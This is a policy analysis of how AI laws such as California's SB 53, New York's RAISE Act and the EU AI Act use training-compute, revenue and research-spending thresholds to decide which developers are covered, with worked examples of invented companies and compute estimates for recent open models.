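Compliance can delay a small start-up as well as add to its expenses. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a conversation published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Guido Appenzeller describes start-ups of perhaps seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. They spend much of their funding on computing power. If such a company has to write an impact report, it must hire someone or pay an outside firm, and it falls behind its competitors in the meantime. Appenzeller adds that a few doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, so a large training run no longer implies a large organisation.

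The same example weakens the argument about compliance costs. A company that can pay $139 million for one training run can presumably find $2 million for compliance, less than 1.5 per cent of the run's cost. Delay and distraction are the stronger objections for such a company, and revenue is only an indirect measure of either. Appenzeller thinks the link to revenue is reasonable because companies with half a billion dollars in sales usually have lawyers and accountants already, though he concedes that there are exceptions.

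### Why training cost was hard to use

A cost test is also meant to separate rich developers from poor ones, and its advantage is that it measures the model in question. The main difficulty is deciding whose costs to count. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, compare an AI model with a large building. One developer usually pays for a building, so its cost is a fair sign of that developer's size, but several companies may pay for different stages of a model.

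In the simplest case, one company spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another company spent $40 million training. The fine-tuned model cost either $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether the rule counts the earlier training. A company that builds an image generator from models that two other developers trained would need their cost figures to work out its own total. Developers of open models often don't publish those figures, and may not know them if they also started from someone else's work.

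Appenzeller and Perault's most striking example is a model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Llama, an open model from Meta, on about a million examples of step-by-step reasoning that another DeepSeek model had generated. They estimate that:

- the final training run cost less than $1,000
- the research behind the reasoning examples very likely cost millions
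- all the related research at both companies cost close to $1 billion

The lowest estimate may be slightly too low. If each example had 5,000 tokens, the usual formula gives 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or about $3,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Even so, the highest estimate is several hundred thousand times the lowest, and a $100 million threshold falls between them.

Another problem is that some cost tests add up a company's training costs without specifying a time period, as Matt Perault, the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, points out in the a16z conversation. Under such a rule, every developer that stays in business eventually crosses $100 million. Appenzeller says some start-ups have spent that much within their first twelve months.

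These objections are weaker against the tests that legislators wrote. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90 per cent of the true cost of a model comes before its final training run. But their estimate includes work such as data curation and software development, while SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act counted only the cost of compute. Dropping the cost test solved only part of the problem, because the current laws still have to specify whose compute counts when one company fine-tunes another's model. A revenue test avoids this question because each company's sales are its own, and its accountants already add them up every year.

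### How the laws count revenue

The test uses gross revenue, which is what a company takes in from sales before subtracting costs. A developer that sells $600 million of services is above the threshold even if it loses $2 billion. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory that has raised $5 billion and sold nothing is below the threshold.

The revenue doesn't have to come from AI or from sales in California. A bank that trained a frontier model would count its interest and fees. The July 2025 amendments counted only the developer's own revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A large company could have avoided that test by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with few sales of its own. The final law prevents this by also counting the revenue of affiliates. The revenue of a start-up's outside backers probably isn't counted,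 because a company with a minority stake and no control would not normally be an affiliate.

Finally, the test looks at the preceding calendar year, which delays its effect on fast-growing companies. Suppose a start-up sells $2.8 million in January 2026, its first month of sales, and its monthly sales then grow by $2.8 million each month. In March 2027 it sells $42 million, a rate of just over $500 million a year. But it sold only about $218 million in 2026, so it stays in the lower tier throughout 2027. Its 2027 sales come to about $622 million, so it enters the upper tier on 1 January 2028, nine months after it reached the $500 million rate.

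One complaint about SB 53, made by a16z, is that it would put a company with only tens of employees in the same category as Google and Microsoft. The company a16z cites reached an annual revenue rate of $500 million after about fifteen months of selling its product. The delay would give such a company some months to prepare. More importantly, the company would be in that category only if it had also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and many companies with fast-growing AI products have not.

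### Four invented companies

Four examples illustrate the combined effect of the two tests. Arden, an established AI laboratory, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and has $4 billion in revenue, all from AI. Brill, a research start-up, used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, has $20 million in revenue and spends $1.2 billion a year of its investors' money on research. Corwin, a supermarket chain with $8 billion in sales, trained a small forecasting model. Dunmore has twenty employees, sells software to law firms for $4 million a year, and trains only small language models of its own.

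| | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute above 10^26** | Brill: lighter duties | Arden: all duties |
| **Training compute of 10^26 or less** | Dunmore: no duties | Corwin: no duties |

Arden meets both tests and has the full set of duties. Brill meets only the compute test, so it has the lighter duties, and its transparency report doesn't have to assess catastrophic risk. The revenue test also affects enforcement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53's penalty clause as applying to large frontier developers, so Brill could miss a deadline without facing a fine under that clause.

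Corwin and Dunmore differ in size, but neither has any duties because neither has crossed the compute threshold. If Corwin trained its own frontier model, it would enter the upper tier immediately, because its grocery sales already exceed $500 million. If it bought Brill instead, the two would become affiliates and Brill would move into the upper tier.

As a third option, Corwin could pay Brill $300 million to train a model for it. This would raise Brill's revenue to $320 million but leave it in the lower tier, and Corwin would have no duties unless commissioning the work counted as initiating the training. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was pending, warns more generally that size thresholds can favour large buyers that outsource a regulated activity to small, exempt suppliers.

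The EU's AI Act has no revenue test, so Brill, whose model is far above 10^25 FLOP, would face the same presumption of systemic risk as Arden. The Act's preamble calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, to comply without excessive cost. That can make a duty cheaper to meet but doesn't remove it. The Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold, and the Act gives 10,000 registered business users as a benchmark of wide use for that purpose. A small company with a popular model could therefore face heavier rules in Europe before it earned much money.

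### The dispute over company size

The argument is about Brill, because a revenue test changes nothing for developers that never reach 10^26 operations. Each side in the debate also had an interest in where the threshold was set.

Andreessen Horowitz wanted a revenue threshold to replace the compute threshold. Appenzeller and Perault argue that a fixed amount of compute soon stops being exceptional because chips keep getting faster, whereas a company with high revenue has a successful product and money for compliance. They would prefer laws about harmful uses of AI to laws about its development, and consider a revenue threshold the least bad way to exempt start-ups. Their firm invests in those start-ups and would benefit from the exemption. They think a Texas proposal of $100 billion would separate large companies from small ones, but criticise a Colorado proposal of $5 million for catching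 many start-ups. California's threshold of $500 million is much closer to the Colorado figure, though Perault later said it was not totally arbitrary.

Revenue alone doesn't identify AI developers. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. A law would still need a way to pick out the few that build powerful models. The state laws use compute for this, though it is an imperfect measure.

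Anthropic supported both SB 53 and its exemption for small companies. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, it argues that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens. The point about likelihood supports the compute test better than the revenue test, because the compute test already exempts small companies that haven't developed a powerful model. The revenue test helps only the few that have, and the point about burdens applies to those companies.

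Anthropic's own interest is mixed. It is a covered company, and it says in its letter that the law would formalise practices it already follows, so compliance should cost it less than a rival starting from nothing. It also welcomes the law for preventing competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back their safety programmes. A low-revenue competitor like Brill would be partly exempt, so by supporting the exemption Anthropic gave up some protection from new entrants. Anthropic praised the exemption again shortly before the law took effect.

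The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, took the opposite view in a joint letter. They argued that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size", because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. The associations represent, among others, large technology companies that would have the full set of duties under SB 53 and would gain if smaller competitors had them too. That doesn't make the argument wrong, because if a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is dangerous enough to justify a risk framework at Arden, a similar model is presumably dangerous enough at Brill.

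But the letter wrongly says that the September text covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if their developers have at least $500 million in revenue. By then the bill had a lower tier that required smaller developers of these models to report safety incidents and publish basic information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had appeared only late the week before. The letter's criticism is sound for the framework and the risk assessments, since low-revenue developers are exempt from those requirements.

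The Chamber's best support came from the Working Group, which warned in its report that general measures of company size "may inadvertently ignore key players", again citing DeepSeek. It added that such measures could also cover big companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. California's design largely avoids this second problem, since Corwin has no duties until it trains a frontier model. The lower tier reduces the risk of ignoring key players but doesn't remove it.

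*More on SB 53* accepts the practical case for the exemption, which is that heavy compliance costs could protect established companies from new competitors. But it calls the exemption logically inconsistent, since a lean start-up's model is no safer than the same model trained by a large company. It also argues that thresholds distort growth, since companies may try to stay just below them, as French firms are known to do at fifty employees. At $500 million the effect is probably small. If crossing the threshold cost $2 million a year, few companies would turn down much business to avoid it.

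The legislature seems to have seen the exemption as provisional. It wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. It thus conceded the Chamber's point in principle but put off acting on it. That is easier to defend for a disclosure law, where wrongly exempting a company mainly means missing information, than it would be for a law that restricted dangerous models directly.

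### Requiring both tests or either one

A law that applies only to companies meeting both the compute and revenue tests covers fewer companies than one that applies to those meeting either. It burdens fewer companies that pose little risk, but misses more of the dangerous ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes the same trade-off for compulsory audits and notes that people differ in which mistake they would rather tolerate.

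A company must meet both the compute test and the revenue test to fall in California's upper tier. If either test were enough, with the same thresholds, Arden, Brill and Corwin would all be in that tier. Brill would qualify because of the compute used to train its model, but Corwin would have to write a catastrophic-risk framework because of its revenue from groceries, as would thousands of similar companies.

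Anthropic (2026) proposed a more sensible version in a framework published in June. It would cover developers that trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Arden would meet all three tests. The proposal would also cover Brill because of its research spending, despite its tiny revenue, while Corwin and Dunmore would remain exempt. It restores the spending alternative, which was in Anthropic's 2025 examples but which California left out, and lowers the compute threshold to the EU's level.

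It would also replace total revenue with revenue from AI. This would keep a supermarket chain that trained a single frontier model out of the upper tier, unless it spent heavily on research. However, it would bring back the kind of accounting dispute that made training cost awkward. If a company adds a chatbot to its search engine, it isn't obvious how much of its advertising income comes from AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses "AI-related revenue" where the longer framework has "AI-derived", and a company that rents chips to AI laboratories might have a lot of AI-related revenue but arguably no AI-derived revenue.

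### Research spending as the test

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base coverage mainly on the company. Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It has no compute threshold. (Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the paper states that it does not represent the government's views.)

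There are three main arguments for a threshold based on a company's spending. First, training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers now get large gains by letting a model work longer on each question. For example, o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP but did better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models of the time. Second, some serious risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Third, the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their technology, so legislators would have to revise a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold.

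The paper compares this approach with financial regulation. American law places many duties on banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation starts with the individual product, since a maker's actions don't normally make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank. SB 53 already partly regulates developers as institutions. A model's compute triggers its duties, but they cover matters such as internal governance and the security of unreleased models. The paper calls such a mixture a sensible intermediate step.

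A spending test handles shared development more easily than the old cost test. SB 1047 used the cost of a single model, which required adding up the contributions of everyone involved. Under a spending test, each company counts only its own spending for the year. This test also covers Brill, and can do so before Brill finishes a model, whereas Brill's revenue may not rise until years later.

But spending is harder to define than revenue. Suppose a company buys $2 billion of chips, expects them to last four years, and uses half their capacity for research and the rest to serve customers. Its research spending on chips for the year could be $2 billion, $500 million or $250 million, depending on the accounting rule, and only the first is above the threshold. The sample statute also defines the research that counts partly by whether it aims to build models with abilities comparable to typical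 human cognition, and lawyers could dispute what that phrase means.

Ball and Ramakrishnan address two other objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several companies. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be conspicuous. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less than $1 billion. They reply that the leading companies would still need rules of their own, but for the risks from everyone else, they admit, "we do not have any very good answer". A spending test, like a revenue test, can therefore miss a company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

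A bill before the California legislature sets thresholds for both spending and compute. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. It would apply to "very large frontier developers", defined as those that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research, including compute and staff pay, over the past twelve months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The authors support the bill because they think it could slow AI development, and they have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, which also sponsored SB 53.

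SB 27 would require more than disclosure. From April 2027, it would limit the share of a developer's compute that could go to frontier research and make the developer wait before using a new model to speed up that research. The bill doesn't yet specify the limit or the waiting period. These duties help explain why the bill has no revenue test. The effect of a cap on research compute grows with the amount of research a company does, so it doesn't weigh most on small companies as a fixed cost would. Research spending, unlike sales, measures the activity the bill is trying to restrain.

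Lifland and colleagues think the combination of the two tests creates a loophole. Only research spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward the $1 billion, so a developer could stay under the spending threshold by moving enough of its work to models just below that size. They think better algorithms are already making such models good enough that the developer would lose little by doing this. They also worry that large developers could leave research to start-ups. A start-up that spent less than $1 billion could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any waiting period, and the large developer might then get the results.

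## Which developers the two tests miss and which they catch by mistake

The compute and revenue tests miss some developers whose models rival those the laws cover, and they can catch companies whose models pose no unusual danger. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue in *Beyond FLOPs* that any compute threshold will make both mistakes. At the end of 2026, the omissions are the bigger problem, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading proprietary ones, yet their developers probably used well under 10^26 FLOP to train them.

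### Laboratories with little revenue

A laboratory can have enough money to train a frontier model but almost no sales. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is an example. Reuters reported in September 2024 that it had ten employees, had raised $1 billion, and planned to spend a couple of years on research before bringing a product to market. At the earlier estimate of $139 million for a run of 10^26 operations, $1 billion would pay for seven runs and little else. Such a laboratory has only the lighter duties if it trains a frontier model while its sales are below $500 million.

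A laboratory that neither sells nor releases its models could use a frontier model internally for years and only have to report incidents to the state, be truthful about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers. Transparency reports are required only when a model is released, and only large frontier developers have to send confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

Few laboratories can be in this position, since each must be able to pay for a very large training run. Outsiders can't easily count them, because private companies rarely publish their accounts or training compute.

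Because the revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year, such a laboratory could stay in the lower tier for about eleven months after its sales reached the threshold. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and the stronger K3.1 Pro in October. At that pace, a developer could release three major models before its full duties began.

### Capable models trained below 10^26

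In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was the standard example of a capable model below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Both the California Working Group and the state's Chamber of Commerce cited its maker. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for o1, which it calls a speculative guess, is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both estimates are right, the threshold would have missed R1 and the leading model it imitated.

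R1 attracted more attention than use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used it for economically valuable work, and contrasts it with two open models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

The formula from the earlier section (6 × active parameters × tokens) gives rough estimates for the newer models. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states both inputs for the company's two V4 models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese guide to the model's pre-training, notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the number of tokens, the chips or the chip-hours. The estimate below therefore assumes that K3 was trained on as many tokens as the larger V4 model.

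| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |

The K3 estimate could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the result. Pre-training alone would reach 10^26 operations only with about 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times DeepSeek's total. The hardware method supports the same conclusion. Wallstreetcn expects Moonshot's resources to be similar to DeepSeek's and mentions thousands of Nvidia Hopper chips. If Moonshot used 5,000 of them, each running at 10^15 operations per second and 40 per cent utilisation, it would need about four months to reach the estimate in the table and about nineteen months to reach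 10^26.

Reinforcement learning and other later training also count toward the threshold, but the table leaves them out. To lift K3 above 10^26, they would have had to use almost four times as much compute as its pre-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further post-training, which puts it somewhat closer to the threshold. Both models are probably below it, but only Moonshot can be sure.

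They also perform very well by many measures. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026), a paper on how investors responded to R1 and K3, reports that K3 ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of how well AI agents do office work. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

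The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), however, found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published with K3 covered cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, the main subjects of frontier AI laws. K3 also did worse at research-level mathematics than GPT-5.2-Pro, which was then seven months old. *On Kimi K3*, a sceptical review, concludes that once you correct for its unusually good benchmark scores, K3 may be about as useful as its size suggests. K3 is strong at coding and office work, but its published scores don't establish whether it could help someone make a weapon.

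The gap is much smaller in Europe. On these estimates, K3's training compute is about twice the EU threshold of 10^25, so its developer would have to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes within 3 per cent of the threshold before its later training, which very likely pushes it over.

### Distilled models

A developer can also get a capable model with little compute by training it on the outputs of a larger, better one. The European Commission expressly excludes the larger model's training compute from the smaller model's total, and the American definitions have no provision for including it.

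Epoch AI's review suggests how much compute this saves. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's Qwen models. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 62 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 94 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. R1 itself scored 72 and 97 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that this kind of training needs about 4 billion tokens of data. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that takes less than 10^21 FLOP on top of the model's original training, or under a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold.

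The savings shrink when a model has to be good at many things. The smallest Qwen version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 34 per cent on the science questions. Distilled models often do badly at recalling facts, and they may be better at benchmarks than at other tasks. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Leading developers can also keep their best models private, which prevents others from distilling them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models, but how much their models gained is unknown.

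The first version of New York's RAISE Act counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the Act defined distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Reason Foundation adds that this covered only smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build.

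Even so, the clause would have been hard to apply. The definition did not say how to test for "similar" capabilities, so it was unclear whether the Qwen model that scored 62 per cent to R1's 72 had them. The larger model also had to be a frontier model. R1, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, was not, so the clause would not have covered any model distilled from it. A company that distilled somebody else's closed model would usually have had no way to find out how much compute had gone into that model.

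In January 2026, National Law Review expected the distillation clause to survive. It advised companies that had distilled models from GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama to check whether their revenue exceeded $500 million, because distillation alone would not bring them under the Act. The March amendment deleted the clause when New York adopted California's wording. A company in any of the three states can now distil a frontier model without the larger model's compute counting towards the compute threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn found the same clause in an Arizona bill, HB 4098.

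### Compute spent on answering

A developer can also improve a model's results after training by letting it use more compute on each question. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers from which software picks the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none of them attaches any duty to this compute. The state laws also count only training compute.

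DeepSeek's two V4 models illustrate this. The company trained the smaller one, Flash, with about a quarter of the compute it used for Pro. When given more time to reason, Flash did about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks and matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, leading proprietary models of a few months earlier. It still knew fewer facts and did worse on the hardest tasks for AI agents. Ansari gives a more extreme but hypothetical example, in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10^24 in one that works for longer.

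The extra computation for a single question is tiny compared with training. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 10,000-token answer from Pro needs roughly 10^15 operations, which a fast chip at peak speed could do in about one second. A law could not simply add this to the training total, because the amount depends on how hard each user runs the model after its release. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it for a week on one problem without the developer knowing.

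A duty triggered by using a model to answer questions would fall mostly on the companies that run models, many of which are the developer's customers. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor or control models in use and found that working commercial technology already exists for fifteen. None would be adequate against a state that ran the model itself. Monitoring individual questions also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

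Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI make the best defence of the training count. They argue that a model with more training compute tends to do better for any given amount of compute used to answer. The V4 results are consistent with that, but it only means that the training count can rank models that use the same amount of compute on each question. The count can't show that a model below 10^26 is harmless when run for longer.

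### Companies and models caught by mistake

The tests can also be too broad. The compute test excludes most of the big companies in other industries that Bommasani and colleagues worried about, but a large retailer that begins one training run of more than 10^26 operations immediately enters the upper tier.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and the definition has no expiry date. On a literal reading, a retailer that started training one frontier model and then abandoned the project would remain a large frontier developer for as long as its annual revenue exceeded $500 million. It would still have to review its catastrophic-risk framework every year, though it would presumably have little to put in it.

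The compute test can also cover models that take a lot of compute to train but are not especially dangerous. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that models trained on several types of data can need more compute than text-only ones. A large video generator could therefore pass 10^26 even if it could not provide useful information about chemistry, and it would count as a frontier model if its output and uses were general enough.

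Inefficient training can also put a model over a compute threshold. Grok 3, the first model over the American threshold, was probably inefficient for its size, according to Epoch AI. Reason Foundation expects a fixed threshold to keep covering such models while missing newer ones that perform as well with less compute. Unlike the EU's law, the state laws give the developer of a mediocre model trained with a lot of compute no chance to rebut its classification.

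The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" and says it blurs the distinction between frontier models and the many other capable AI systems. Complying costs a developer little compared with the training run that triggers the duty. The effect on the officials who read the reports may matter more. If developers filed transparency reports for a few dozen harmless models, officials would have more to read through to find the worrying one.

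### Whether developers stay below the threshold

A company that would rather not comply might deliberately stay just below a threshold, and there is good evidence of this from other areas of law. Many French labour rules start at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French companies from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than the numbers at other sizes would suggest. It fitted a model of company growth to this pattern and estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Its main estimate of the loss to the French economy was 3.4 per cent of GDP, compared with 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

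Several disclosure and governance rules apply to American listed companies only when their public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, exceeds a set amount. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found that companies clustered just below several of these thresholds, and used the size of the clusters to work out how much companies would give up to avoid the rules. They estimated that the rules cost the median listed company a total of 4.1 per cent of its market value.

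Nobody has yet shown anything like this for training compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that developers might train models only up to the threshold, and argue that this would leave the models more error-prone and biased than if training had continued. They also think compute thresholds could push developers toward more efficient designs. They give no data for either prediction. Compute is expensive, so developers already have a commercial reason to prefer efficient designs, and a general fall in compute use would not prove that the law had caused it.

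Clustering would be hard to detect in any case. The French study had data on every company in the country, whereas Epoch AI expects only about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and most developers don't publish their compute. A single model near a threshold could easily mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated compute is 97 per cent of the EU threshold, but that covers only pre-training. Later stages would need to add just 3 × 10^23 FLOP to exceed the threshold, so the estimate doesn't show that the model was built to stay below it.

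The incentive to stay small is also weaker in AI than in these two cases. A small developer that passes 10^26 takes on only the lighter duties, which cost little compared with the training run. Stopping the run early would also mean selling a worse model. The incentive would be stronger under a law that limited what a developer could do, such as California's proposed SB 27.

### Newsom's objection and the case for a filter

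The best-known argument against size thresholds comes from Governor Newsom, who warned about smaller, specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047. He thought a law aimed only at the biggest models could give the public a false sense of security while "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

Newsom's concern about specialised models, when he vetoed SB 1047, was well founded. A model trained mainly on the genetic sequences of viruses might be dangerous at a size that would be very small for a chatbot. The 2023 executive order therefore set a second threshold for models that used mostly biological sequence data, at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its main threshold. A US Treasury rule that restricts American investment in Chinese AI also has a lower threshold for such models, at 10^24 instead of 10^25. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly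 a year after the veto, adopted the executive order's main threshold but not the biological one, and its definition of a foundation model would exclude a narrow biological model of any size.

His objection also applies to general models that need less compute, such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The usual reply is that a threshold is only a filter and doesn't have to catch everything. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, Anthropic took roughly this position when it endorsed SB 53, calling 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" and accepting that some powerful models might fall outside it. If new abilities appear first in the largest training runs, a law that covers those runs will reveal those abilities early, and governments and software companies can prepare before anyone reproduces them with less compute.

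The reply works only if the biggest developers are first, which they mostly are, and the others are far enough behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight release since 2024 and looked for the first public proprietary model with an equal or better score. The four flagship models he singles out, from Llama 3.1 to Amazon's Ergo, came between 71 and 175 days after their proprietary equals. But compute doesn't predict the order perfectly. Epoch AI points out that the best American and Chinese models aren't always the ones trained with the most compute.

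How far behind the others are depends heavily on the measure.

| Model | Measure | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-AI's own estimate, for reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
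| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index, when its weights came out (Raschka) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Progress Index, when its weights came out (Raschka) | 175 days |

The disagreement over K3 comes partly from what the indexes contain. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is good at both. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead estimates one general ability from many benchmarks, adjusting for the difficulty of each. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar gap from a Mozilla study.

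All these figures are measured backward from the weaker model. Someone preparing for a new danger needs to know how long a developer below the threshold will take to match what the leader has just done. scaling01 estimated this for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. Projecting the trends of Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z AI, gave central estimates of about nine months for either to match it, with a range of six and a half to twelve and a half months. The real wait may have been shorter. In Raschka's comparison, K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1 when K3.1 Pro's weights came out in early November, and scaling01 had rated the earlier Fable 5 almost level with Mythos Preview. However, Raschka used a different index from scaling01.

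Early disclosure can add a few weeks of warning. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before its release. During such a period, a large developer could tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a new ability in its quarterly summary of internal risks, if the summary fell due in time.

On these numbers, the filter gives between two months and a year of warning. That is long enough to fix vulnerable software or warn laboratories that sell genetic material, if the covered developers' reports are specific enough to act on. It is probably too short to bring the next group of developers under the law. New York passed its Act in June 2025, and the duties begin a year and a half later, in January 2027. Before a legislature lowers a threshold, a developer below it could publish the weights of a similar model, and it can't take back copies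 already downloaded.

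## How the thresholds go out of date and how they are revised

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. As computing gets cheaper and developers train bigger models, more models cross it each year. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a model with dangerous abilities can stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt many ordinary models but miss more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. In the EU, the European Commission can change the threshold, while California leaves changes to the legislature. Congress is considering bills that would take other approaches.

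### Why a fixed number drifts

At the rental price assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. If the rental price fell by 25% each year, the same training run would cost $59 million after three years and $33 million after five. Many more companies could then afford such a run, including large companies from other industries that the revenue test would not exempt.

As computing gets cheaper, leading developers mostly use it to train larger models. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. Even at the slower rate, a developer whose biggest model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 in under eleven months.

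Better algorithms have the opposite effect. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The Biden administration adopted the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. If that rate continued, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP then would need about 4 × 10^24 in December 2026.

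That figure is very uncertain. The 95 per cent range for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. At 14 months, matching the abilities of a 2023 model trained at the threshold would still take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though that is only about a sixth of the original compute. The study also measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to skill at designing a weapon or breaking into a computer.

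The revenue threshold also goes out of date. SB 53 sets it at $500 million, with no adjustment for inflation. At 3 per cent inflation, that sum would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so the upper tier would slowly take in smaller companies. The growth of AI companies has a much larger effect. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, announced annualised revenue above $500 million in June 2025 and above $1 billion five months later. Anthropic's own proposal would adjust its $500 million threshold for inflation, but not for this growth.

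### How many models cross each threshold

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts estimated that only a few models had passed 10^26 FLOP, including models from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon.

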